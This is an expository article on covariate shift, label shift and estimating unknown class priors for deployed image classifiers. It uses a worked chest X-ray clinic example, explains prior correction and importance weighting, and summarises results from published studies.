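# Covariate shift, label shift and unknown class priors in deployed vision models

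## Two ways the data can change after a classifier is deployed

An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled images to assign each new image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The usual guarantees about its accuracy assume that the images it classifies after deployment come from the same distribution as the training images, but they often do not. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions of images and labels in training and after deployment.

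Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate most of the problem with an example. In August, a team trains a model to recognise pneumonia using the previous year's chest X-rays, where 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the images must have. There may be an outbreak, or the clinic may have started to X-ray a different group of people or bought a new machine. The team wants to know whether the model is still accurate and how common pneumonia now is, but it has no labels for the January patients.

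Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a model that learned when pneumonia was rare should lean towards "healthy" when in doubt. Their guess is sensible, but it depends on an assumption about what has changed. Without one, the true rate can't be determined from the images alone. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an absurd example in which, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The pictures would stay the same but every prediction would be wrong, and nobody could detect this from unlabelled pictures.

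### Two factorisations

Let x be an image and y its class. The source distribution p is the distribution of the data the classifier learned from, and the target distribution q is the distribution of the data it is used on. The class prior p(y) is the share of each class in the population, which doctors call prevalence. A classifier estimates the posterior p(y|x), the probability of each class given an image. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of images within one class. For pneumonia, it covers all the ways a pneumonia X-ray can look and how common each of them is.

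The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the joint distribution of images and labels:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The left-hand version describes drawing an image and then a label for it, while the right-hand version describes drawing a class and then an image of that class. Both are true of every distribution, but they are useful because each suggests a different thing to hold fixed when the data change.

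**Covariate shift** holds the posterior fixed. The distribution of images changes and the relation from image to label does not:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x)

"Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

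Covariate shift can do harm even though the right answer for each image stays the same. An ideal classifier would need no correction, but real classifiers learn from finite data. As *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out, such learning tends to favour simple rules that fit well where the source images are plentiful. Those rules may fit badly where the target images lie. The cartoons are an extreme case, since a training set of photographs contains none.

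**Label shift** holds the class-conditional distributions fixed. The class priors change, and each class goes on looking the way it did:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)

Label shift is very common in vision systems, often by design. Developers often build a training set by collecting, say, 1,000 images for each of 1,000 categories, but in deployment some categories appear far more often than others. The January outbreak is another example, provided that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as it did in August.

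Under label shift the posterior usually has to change. Bayes' rule gives the new one:

q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) q(k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Take an X-ray with a faint shadow of a kind that is twice as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. If half of all patients are sick, the chance that this patient is sick is two in three. If one patient in ten is sick, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The shadow is the same and the disease is the same, yet the right answer has moved a long way. Lipton and colleagues make the same point with a cough, which means little in ordinary times and rather more during an epidemic.

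Someone who assumes covariate shift will trust the old posteriors wherever the classifier had learned them well, while someone who assumes label shift will revise every uncertain prediction. Assuming label shift also makes the January puzzle more definite. Suppose the model had been catching only half of the true cases in the autumn, with false alarms making up the rest of its 0.1% flag rate. Then a flag rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 10%, so the suspicion was right.

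**Mixed shift** occurs when the class priors and the appearance of the images both change, as they would if the outbreak arrived in the same month as the new X-ray machine. The term is best kept for cases in which both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change, because covariate shift can change the class priors too. For example, if a clinic starts to X-ray older patients, more of its images may show signs of disease. The share of sick patients then rises even though p(y|x) stays the same, so a change in prevalence doesn't prove label shift.

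Opinion about mixed shift has changed. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed it only for completeness, because they thought it was rarer than the pure shifts and impossible to solve at the time. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised the pure assumptions as insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a more structured form of mixed shift. In this form, the ratio q(x, y) / p(x, y) is the product of one function of the image and one function of the class, which is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an outbreak might raise the share of pneumonia cases, and the clinic might then discard blurred X-rays regardless of diagnosis. A new X-ray machine may not fit this pattern, because it can change the images of sick and healthy patients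 in different ways.

The meaning of the labels can also change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call the medical version annotation shift. In their example, some health centres in a project use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan would get different labels in different places. The example of cats becoming dogs overnight is also concept shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except reconciling the labels or annotating some of the images again, so anyone who has only unlabelled images cannot fix the problem.

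The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift, among other names collected in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023). Covariate shift has several meanings. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition in which it occurs when the posterior changes, which is the reverse of the usual definition.

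### Does the class produce the image, or the image the label?

Schölkopf and colleagues propose predicting which factor will stay fixed by looking at what causes what. Their central assumption is that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, meaning that the distribution of the cause carries no information about the mechanism. If one changes, there is then no reason to expect the other to change with it.

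For a classifier, the kind of shift the assumption allows depends on the causal direction. If the image causes the label, the mechanism is p(y|x), which should stay the same when the distribution of images changes. This is covariate shift. If the class causes the image, the mechanism is p(x|y), which should stay the same when the class priors change. This is label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues call the second case anticausal prediction, because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. Their example is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image. Disease works the same way, since pneumonia causes the clouding of the lung that appears on an X-ray.

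Castro and colleagues offer a practical test for medical images, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a photograph of a skin lesion is labeled from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the label, because the laboratory examined the tissue. The biopsy result is a proxy for the cancer that gave the lesion its appearance, so the task is anticausal. If the label is a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing the photograph could well change it, so the image causes the label. The kind of shift to expect therefore depends on where the labels came from, even if the photographs are identical.

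The test does not always give a clear answer. Many medical data sets take their labels from the written reports of radiologists, who may have seen blood tests as well as the scan. Castro and colleagues also consider an expert whose visual judgments agree almost perfectly with biopsy, and they accept that there may be no single correct answer. In the pneumonia example, the labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician did so mainly by reading the X-ray, the label is partly an effect of the image, and the case for label shift is weaker than the phrase "diseases cause symptoms" suggests. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists three competing views on handwritten digits, which are that the digit causes the image, that the image causes the label, and that hidden variables cause both.

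The evidence for the independence assumption is not strong either. Schölkopf and colleagues tested one of its consequences, that extra unlabelled inputs should help a learning algorithm when the label causes the input but not when the input causes the label. They used published results on regression, where the quantity to predict is a number. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven data sets that they judged anticausal, and usually made little improvement in the nine that they judged causal. These results fit the hypothesis, but the data sets are few, the researchers sorted them by their own judgement, and the experiments measured the value of unlabelled data without testing any response to a shift.

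The causal direction is a reason to expect one shift over the other, but it does not guarantee that only one factor will change. A disease may cause the image and still look different in a new population, because of a new strain or a later stage at diagnosis. Label shift then fails even though the class causes the input. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues build the causal direction into their definitions, so that label shift can occur only where the class causes the input. Tasche defines both shifts purely by which conditional distribution stays the same. Tasche's definitions are easier to work with because they do not require knowing the causal direction.

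### When both assumptions hold

Covariate shift and label shift can occur together. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this happens when the label is deterministic, meaning that the image fully determines it.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that a photograph could only be of a cat. Then p(x|k) is zero for every class k except "cat", so the sum in the denominator has only one nonzero term, which is identical to the numerator. The posterior for "cat" is therefore 1 whatever the class priors are, as long as the prior for "cat" is not zero. If every image is like this, the class priors can change by any amount short of removing a class without altering the posteriors. Label shift holds because each class looks the same as before, and covariate shift holds because the relation from image to label is also unchanged.

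Clear photographs of everyday objects come close to this condition. The faint shadow on the X-ray does not, because sick and healthy patients can both have one. A classifier may still be uncertain, however, about an image whose content leaves no real doubt about its class. Knowing the new class priors can improve such a classifier's predictions, and its overall accuracy will still change with the mix of classes if it is more accurate on some classes than on others. The overlap is also one reason why it is often impossible to tell from unlabelled images which shift has occurred.

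### A clinic with two kinds of patient

In an invented example, a clinic uses a classifier to sort images into diseased and healthy. Its sensitivity is 0.9, meaning it flags 90% of the diseased images. Its specificity is 0.8, meaning it clears 80% of the healthy images and wrongly flags the other 20%. The developers trained it on a source population in which half of the images were diseased.

A confusion matrix is a table of how often images of each true class receive each predicted class. For the clinic's source population, as shares of all images, it looks like this:

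| | Truly diseased | Truly healthy | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Cleared | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| All images | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before any shift, the classifier is right on 85% of source images and flags 55% of them as diseased, although only 50% are. It flags too many because false alarms (10% of all images) outnumber missed cases (5%). Counting flags is therefore a poor way to measure prevalence, even in the population the classifier was trained on.

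Most classifiers also report a probability. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the images given a probability of 0.7 are diseased, and likewise for every other value. A calibrated classifier can still misclassify images. The clinic's classifier would be calibrated on the source if it gave every flagged image a probability of 0.82 and every cleared one 0.11, since 0.45 / 0.55 is about 0.82 and 0.05 / 0.45 is about 0.11. But calibration always refers to a particular population, and González and colleagues observe that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two populations that differ by label shift. For example, a probability of two in three was correct for the faint shadow at one prevalence and far too high at another.

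Sensitivity and specificity each describe what the classifier does with images of one class. Label shift doesn't change how the images in each class look, so both numbers stay the same in the target data. The 55% does not carry over, because it also depends on the proportion of patients who have the disease. Under covariate shift, all three numbers can change.

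## What unlabelled images can and cannot reveal about the change

Suppose that, some months after deployment, the clinic's classifier flags 27% of images instead of 55%. Nobody has labeled the new images, so the clinic's only evidence is the flagged share. It wants to know how common the disease now is and what to conclude about a flagged patient.

If label shift holds, the classifier still flags 90% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones. Write π for the new prevalence. Then

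0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27

and π is 0.10. Diseased patients with a flag then make up 9% of all patients, and healthy patients with a flag 18%. A flagged patient is therefore ill with probability 9/27, or 33%.

Now suppose instead that covariate shift holds, and treat the flag as the input in place of the full image. A flagged patient is then as likely to be ill as before (82%), and so is a cleared patient (11%). The prevalence is

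0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.11 ≈ 0.30

| | Label shift | Covariate shift on the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 33% | 82% |
| Chance that a cleared patient is ill | 1% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 73% |
| Specificity | 80% | 93% |
| Most accurate decision on a flagged patient | Healthy | Diseased |

Under label shift, the clinic would be right 81% of the time if it followed the flags and 90% if it declared everyone healthy. Under covariate shift, the figures are 87% and 70%. A clinic might still want to follow up patients with a 33% risk, since missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, but it would want to know that the risk was 33% rather than 82%.

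With a million images, we could measure the 27% more precisely, but both answers would still fit. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that several assumptions can be compatible with the same data and still call for different actions.

### Prevalence under covariate shift

Prevalence changes in both columns of the table. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, found many papers on estimating class priors under label shift and only one devoted mainly to doing so under covariate shift. One possible reason is that changes in prevalence look smaller when calculated under covariate shift. In the clinic, prevalence falls by 40 percentage points under label shift and by 20 under covariate shift. But there is no general limit on how much prevalence can change under covariate shift. If the clinic began to receive only images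 with unmistakable signs of disease, prevalence would approach 100% without any change in p(y|x).

Under covariate shift, the new prior of a class is the average of its old posterior over the target images, so the priors are in principle easy to estimate. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, contrasts this with counting predicted classes, which is not justified under covariate shift unless the classifier is perfect.

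However, the average has to be taken over the images. The clinic's calculation used only the flags, which further assumes that a flagged patient is as likely to be ill as before. Suppose that half of the flagged source images were obvious cases, with a 98% chance of disease, and half were doubtful ones, with a 66% chance, which average to the 82%. If nine in ten flagged images are now doubtful, a flagged patient has a 69% chance of being ill, although the probability of disease given each image has not changed. So covariate shift can hold for the images and fail for the flag. Tasche proves that covariate shift is guaranteed to hold for a simplified input, whatever the new mix of images, only if that input keeps all the information that the image carries about the class.

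Label shift always survives such a simplification, which is why sensitivity and specificity carry over to the target.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The labels can change while the images stay the same, as when images once labelled "cat" are now labelled "dog". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that an accuracy estimate based on the images alone would then show no change, and could be arbitrarily wrong.

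That argument allows any change at all, but even reasonable assumptions about the change may not be enough to guarantee success. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied algorithms that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and must then classify the target. They considered three assumptions, which were covariate shift, a close similarity between the source and target inputs, and the existence of a single classifier, from a known simple family, with low error on both. They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when only covariate shift and one of the other two are assumed.

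In their simplest example, twelve evenly spaced points on a line belong alternately to the source and the target. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point ever has two different labels. The two sets are spread along the line in nearly the same way, and each can be classified without error. But a classifier that cuts the line at one place and fits the source perfectly will get almost every target point wrong.

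A new photograph almost never matches a training photograph pixel for pixel. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) gives the example of SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which have no images in common. The paper calls covariate shift "often meaningless" for images because, in cases like this, there is no shared image on which to compare the two posteriors. Practical methods convert images into features, where the two collections may overlap. These methods need covariate shift to hold for the features, but it may hold for the images and not for the features. People who assume covariate shift for photographs usually mean something stronger than the definition, which is that images the model represents similarly have similar labels.

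Corrections can also make a model less accurate. A standard correction for covariate shift gives each source image an importance weight, so that the weighted source images resemble the target images. Ben-David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the algorithm, where this reweighting greatly reduces error on one task and greatly increases it on the other. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes failures of another correction, which adjusts a trained network's internal features so that their statistics on new images match those on the old images. This correction can fail even when covariate shift holds and the class priors have not changed. One of the paper's real examples is adding a black border to the images, which rarely changes the correct label.

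Unlabelled images are valuable once an assumption connects them to the source labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually cheap to collect.

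In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) present an impossibility result for classifiers that return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. They require the set to contain the true class at least, for example, 90% of the time for every class separately, so that a good average cannot hide repeated failures on a rare disease. A system can always meet this requirement by listing every class, but that list would be useless to a doctor, so the difficulty is keeping the sets small.

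Their proof compares two target populations with identical images. In one, a disease appears only in a group of images where the classifier recognises it easily. In the other, it also appears in a second group, where the classifier scores it as unlikely. Any rule that works without target labels must produce the same label sets for both populations. To cover the disease in the harder population, the rule has to list it for many images in the second group. It must then list the disease for the same images in the easier population, where none of them show it. The theorem allows any kind of shift. Under label shift, the disease would have to look the same in the target as in the source, which could be true of at most one of the two populations.

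Labeled examples from the target solve the problem, but it takes many of them. With 60 classes, a 90% requirement and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 per class before it can exclude each class from at least some prediction sets.

Experiments on real changes of image style also compared a single cut-off for all classes with a separate cut-off for each class, both set on source data. When the images changed from clip art to photographs, separate cut-offs raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. When the images changed from sketches to photographs, in a dataset with 345 classes, separate cut-offs raised coverage of the worst class from 46% to 62%, but lowered average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and almost tripled the size of the prediction sets. The source cut-offs gave no way to predict which outcome would occur.

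### When label shift identifies the priors

Label shift is a strong enough assumption to make the class priors recoverable in most cases. Under label shift the target images are a mixture of the source classes in new proportions:

q(x) = Σₖ q(k) p(x|k)

Under label shift, q(x) = Σₖ q(k) p(x|k), where q(x) is the distribution of target images, q(k) is the proportion of class k among them, and p(x|k) is the distribution of images within class k. Unlabelled target images reveal q(x), and labelled source images reveal each p(x|k), so only the proportions q(k) are unknown. The two main estimation methods, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) and Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS), both look for proportions that make the two sides of the equation agree.

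Garg and colleagues give two conditions for a unique solution. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the class-conditional distributions must be linearly independent. Linear independence means that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights.

Suppose first that the target contains a new class. In the clinic, 10% of patients have the old disease, 20% have a new one that the classifier also flags 90% of the time, and the rest are healthy. The classifier flags 41% of the images. Solving the label shift equation gives a prevalence of 30% for the old disease, three times the true figure. The equation has no term for the new disease, so patients who have it are counted in the existing classes, and the error can't be detected from the flagged share.

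Without linear independence, several sets of proportions fit equally well. For example, if two diseases look identical on an X-ray, the images can reveal their combined share but not how it divides between them. The same problem can occur when all the classes look different. A classifier might flag 90% of severe cases, 50% of moderate cases and 10% of mild ones. If it flags half of the images, all the patients may be moderate cases, or half may be severe and half mild.

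In this last example, the images themselves might be enough to determine the class proportions, because moderate cases may have features that neither of the other classes has, but the flag does not record those features. A method that uses only predicted classes therefore needs the distributions of predictions for each class to be linearly independent, which means the confusion matrix must be invertible. The clinic's matrix is invertible because its classifier flags diseased images more often than healthy ones. If it flagged 30% of both, the flagged share would be 30% at every prevalence.

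A developer can check linear independence on labelled source data. Checking for new classes is harder, because a new disease may resemble an old one. Unlabelled images can sometimes refute label shift. Under label shift, the flagged share in the clinic must lie between 20%, if everyone is healthy, and 90%, if everyone is ill, so a share of 15% would rule it out. No flagged share would rule out covariate shift, because Tasche showed in a 2026 paper that any distribution of target images is compatible with it, as long as images of the same kinds occur in the source. A statistical test for telling the two shifts apart can therefore give evidence against label shift if the fit is poor, but a good fit does not establish label shift.

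### Assumptions that allow both shifts

Estimating mixed shift still requires assuming that something stays fixed. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) notes that, without further constraints, labelled source data and unlabelled target data are generally not enough to recover a change in p(x|y). Researchers have proposed several constraints weaker than pure label shift.

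**Factorizable joint shift**, a label shift followed by a covariate shift, includes both pure shifts as special cases. That makes it attractive, but also too flexible for the priors to be identified. For two classes, Tasche reported in 2023 that any given set of target images is compatible with every prevalence strictly between 0 and 1. The clinic's 27% fits a prevalence of 20% and a prevalence of 50% equally well, but the chance that a flagged patient is ill is 62% in the first case and 95% in the second.

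The assumption is more useful if the prevalence is known from elsewhere, such as a survey with blood tests. The clinic could then work out the new posteriors: if the survey gave 20%, the answer for a flagged patient would be 62%. Without such a figure, the clinic needs another constraint. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that the distribution of images changes by the same factor in every class:

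q(x|y) / p(x|y) = h(x)

They prove that this identifies the priors if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target. Their motivation is that the symptoms of a known disease may change, as they did after the arrival of COVID-19. The constraint is tighter than it looks, because h has to average to 1 within each class. If the clinic has only a flag, the only possible factor is 1, and the estimate is 10%, the same as under label shift. Full images allow other factors, but a new X-ray machine could still break the assumption, and unlabelled images may not reveal it.

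**Sparse joint shift**, which Chen and colleagues introduced, lets the class and a few features change together. Let z be those few features and x the rest of the input. The assumption is that

q(x | y, z) = p(x | y, z)

One example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, departures rise in some American states and fall in others, but within each state, both the customers who leave and those who stay look the same as before. The label shift assumption may then hold within each state but fail for the country as a whole.

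The priors are then identifiable if the remaining features distinguish the classes well enough, again in the sense of linear independence. If it is not known which features have changed, z must also contain no more than half of all the features. Otherwise, two explanations could involve different sets of changed features, with no feature unchanged in both. Chen and colleagues' algorithm reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% on datasets with natural shifts.

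The original definition suits tables of customer data better than images, because a new X-ray machine can change every pixel. Tasche extends it so that z can be any summary of the input, such as a patient's age group and sex. The clinic would estimate the prevalence in each group using that group's confusion matrix, and then combine the results. Choosing z when medical knowledge does not suggest one is an open problem.

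Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, concentrate on the case in which p(y|z) changes, and call their version the **conditional probability shift model**. It uses the same equation as sparse joint shift but leaves out the case where only the mix of z changes, because the posteriors given x and z then stay the same. It also drops the requirement that z be small, since the user chooses z in advance. The new posterior is

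q(y | x, z) ∝ p(y | x, z) · q(y | z) / p(y | z)

where the symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

In their example, two age groups are equally large. The disease affects 40% of patients over 40 and 20% of younger patients in the source, and 50% and 10% in the target. Overall prevalence is 30% in both, so a method that looks only for a change in the class priors finds nothing to correct. If the clinic's classifier kept its usual sensitivity and specificity in both groups, it would flag 41% of patients before and after the change. The flagged share would change only within the age groups, rising from 48% to 55% among older patients and falling from 34% to 27% among younger ones. By the formula, the chance that a flagged younger patient is ill would drop from 53% to 33%, which changes the most accurate decision from "ill" to "not ill".

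Because q(y|z) is not observed in the target, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate it with a regression model and the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. In tests on synthetic data and on MIMIC, a hospital database, their method had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) than methods for label shift and sparse joint shift. The advantage was clearest when p(y|z) changed but the overall priors did not, the case they designed it for.

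In the age example, the clinic can rule out label shift without labels, because no change in overall prevalence alone could produce the flag rates within each age group. But covariate shift, with age and the flag as the inputs, fits those rates perfectly. The flagged younger patient's risk would stay at 53% under covariate shift but would be 33% under conditional probability shift, so the clinic again has two answers that imply opposite decisions.

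Tasche also suggests comparing prevalence estimates from the whole population with estimates from separate groups. If label shift holds, they should agree however the clinic forms the groups. A clear disagreement is therefore evidence against label shift, but agreement is only weak evidence for it, since both calculations give 30% in the age example, where label shift fails.

Covariate shift and sparse joint shift lead to the same answer if only the mix of ages has changed and the images within each age group have the same distribution as before, provided that the classifier can distinguish the classes within each group. The clinic can look for such a change without labels. When these conditions hold, it can keep its old posteriors, as long as they take age into account.

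## Using new class priors when they are known, and deciding when they are not

If the clinic has good reason to believe that label shift holds, and has estimated the new prevalence at 10% from a survey with blood tests, it can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining it.

### Correcting the outputs

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images within a class, first in the source and then in the target:

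p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift these two are equal, so

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y) · p(x)/q(x)

The last factor is the same for every class and only affects the scale, which leaves

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

The formula multiplies the classifier's original probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new prior to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It needs only the classifier's outputs and the two sets of priors, so nobody has to model what a diseased image looks like.

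The clinic's classifier, trained on equal priors, gives an image a score of 0.80 for disease. At 10% prevalence, "diseased" gets 0.80 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.16 and "healthy" gets 0.20 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.36, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. "Healthy" is now the more likely class, as it is for every image with an original disease score below 0.90.

The formula assumes that the old probabilities were right. Neural networks are often overconfident, and if the 0.80 should have been 0.65, the corrected figure would be 17% instead of 31%. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, therefore calibrate and correct in one step. They rescale the network's scores and add an offset for each class, choosing both on labelled development images weighted by q(y)/p(y). If a class's prior is set to zero, for example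 because a small survey found no cases, the formula will never predict that class, however clear the image.

The alternative to correcting the outputs is to retrain with the new class frequencies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) compared the two on long-tailed training sets, in which a few classes supply most of the images and many classes have very few. The test sets had equal numbers of each class, and both methods used the true priors. On ImageNet photographs, correction raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.3%, while a network retrained on resampled images reached 30.0%. One likely reason is that resampling repeats the few images of each rare class. The gap was smaller when the training set was balanced and the test set long-tailed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, correction reached 69.1% and retraining 67.3%. Sipka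 and colleagues retrained only once per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

Accuracy after correcting for new class priors also depends on which old priors go into the formula, because a network may not have learned the class frequencies of its training set exactly. On the scene dataset Places365, dividing by the share of each label in the training set gave 28.0% accuracy, while dividing by the network's average prediction on the same images gave 33.0%.

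### Costs

A corrected probability is not yet a decision, which also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a patient's risk is r, not calling the patient back has an expected cost of 10r, and calling the patient back has an expected cost of 1 − r. Calling back is cheaper when r is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. With more than two classes, the rule is to choose the class k that minimises

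Σⱼ c(j, k) q(j|x)

where c(j, k) is the cost of deciding on k when the truth is j.

At 10% prevalence, a flagged patient in the clinic has a 33% risk and a cleared patient a 1% risk, so the clinic should call back the flagged patients and nobody else. For 1,000 patients, counting a false alarm as 1:

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call back flagged patients | 10 | 180 | 81% | 280 |
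| Call back nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Call back everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

The most accurate policy has the highest cost, but the clinic still needs to correct the prior when it takes costs into account. Without the correction, it would estimate a cleared patient's risk at 11%, which is above the threshold, and call back everyone.

The clinic's original cut-off of 0.5 happens to work well here. An old score of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected risk of 10%, so the cut-off is best if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the same cut-off would be best only if a miss were 99 times as bad. A cut-off chosen at one prevalence is therefore not generally the best at another, as Godau and colleagues confirmed on 24 two-class medical tasks.

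### The remedy for covariate shift

Under covariate shift the old posteriors still hold, but the classifier may have learned them badly where source images were scarce. Importance weighting is meant to correct this. Let ℓ(x, y) be the classifier's loss on an image x with label y. Its average loss on the target is

Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p(x, y) · q(x)/p(x) · ℓ(x, y)

where the sums run over all images and labels. The right-hand side is an average over the source, where labels are available, with each image weighted by q(x)/p(x). Training on the weighted images therefore aims at low error on the target. Lipton and colleagues credit the idea to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000.

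The weights can be hard to find. Counting flags gives flagged images a weight of 0.27/0.55 = 0.49 and cleared images a weight of 0.73/0.45 = 1.62, but the clinic cannot find weights for whole images by counting, because no two are alike. A common approach is to train a second classifier to tell source images from target images and derive the weights from its outputs. However, this classifier may separate them almost perfectly by using irrelevant details, such as the noise of a particular X-ray machine. Most source images then get weights near zero, and the result depends on only a handful of images.

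Small differences in individual features also multiply into large weights. If an image had 100 independent features, each 10% more common in the target than in the source, its weight would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Lipton and colleagues note that the kernel methods often used to estimate these ratios scale poorly to large datasets and do badly on high-dimensional data.

Each remedy does harm under the other shift. Suppose first that covariate shift holds for the flag, prevalence in the clinic has fallen to 30%, and a survey has measured it correctly. The true risks are still 82% for flagged patients and 11% for cleared ones, but the prior correction would lower them to 66% and 5%. With a threshold of 1/11, about 9%, the clinic would wrongly send the cleared patients home, raising the expected loss per 1,000 patients from 698 to 860.

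If label shift holds but the clinic weights its training images by q(x)/p(x), every flagged image gets the same weight whether the patient is ill or healthy, so 82% of the flagged weight still belongs to diseased images. The retrained classifier would still give a disease probability of 82% for flagged images, when the true figure is 33%, and 11% for unflagged images, when the true figure is 1%. The clinic would then call back everyone, at a cost of 900 instead of 280. Weighting by class, using q(y)/p(y), would help under label shift.

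### Keeping the training priors, or assuming equal ones

Often no survey of the target priors is available. One option is to leave the classifier unchanged, which assumes that the target priors equal the training priors. If they do, and the classifier has learned the posteriors, no other rule is more accurate. If the priors have changed only slightly, leaving the classifier unchanged loses little accuracy.

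Another response is to assume that all classes are equally common. Then q(y) is the same for every class, so the formula reduces to dividing by the training priors, p(y). *Inverse Image Frequency for Long-tailed Image Recognition* (2022) derives the usual version, **logit adjustment**, which subtracts log p(y) from the network's score for each class before choosing the highest. Developers can also build the assumption into training by balancing the training set or using an adjusted loss such as balanced softmax.

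If the posteriors are right, the equal-prior rule gives the highest possible balanced accuracy whatever the target priors are, because label shift leaves the accuracy on each class unchanged. But the rule can lower ordinary accuracy. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. Dividing out the training priors helped when the target classes were about equally common, but lowered accuracy when the target kept the imbalance of the training set.

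Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured the trade-off over a wide range of priors. They trained on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. They then tested on sets in which the commonest class outnumbered the rarest by up to 50 to 1, either in the same order as in training or in reverse. The third row below uses a method from *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2020), which adjusts the outputs to the true target priors. Accuracy is in percent:

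| Rule | Same order, 50 to 1 | Same order, 10 to 1 | Equal | Reversed, 10 to 1 | Reversed, 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training priors | 66.1 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Assume equal priors | 63.2 | 59.5 | 52.3 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Use true priors | 65.8 | 60.6 | 52.3 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| Combine three experts | 69.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

These scores are low by current standards, but the pattern is useful. Assuming equal priors lowered the score by about 3 points when the target was most like the training set and raised it by 13 when the order of class frequencies was fully reversed. When the frequencies differed by only 2 to 1, in either order, assuming equal priors came within half a point of using the true ones. So someone who expects a fairly even mix of classes gains little from knowing the exact priors.

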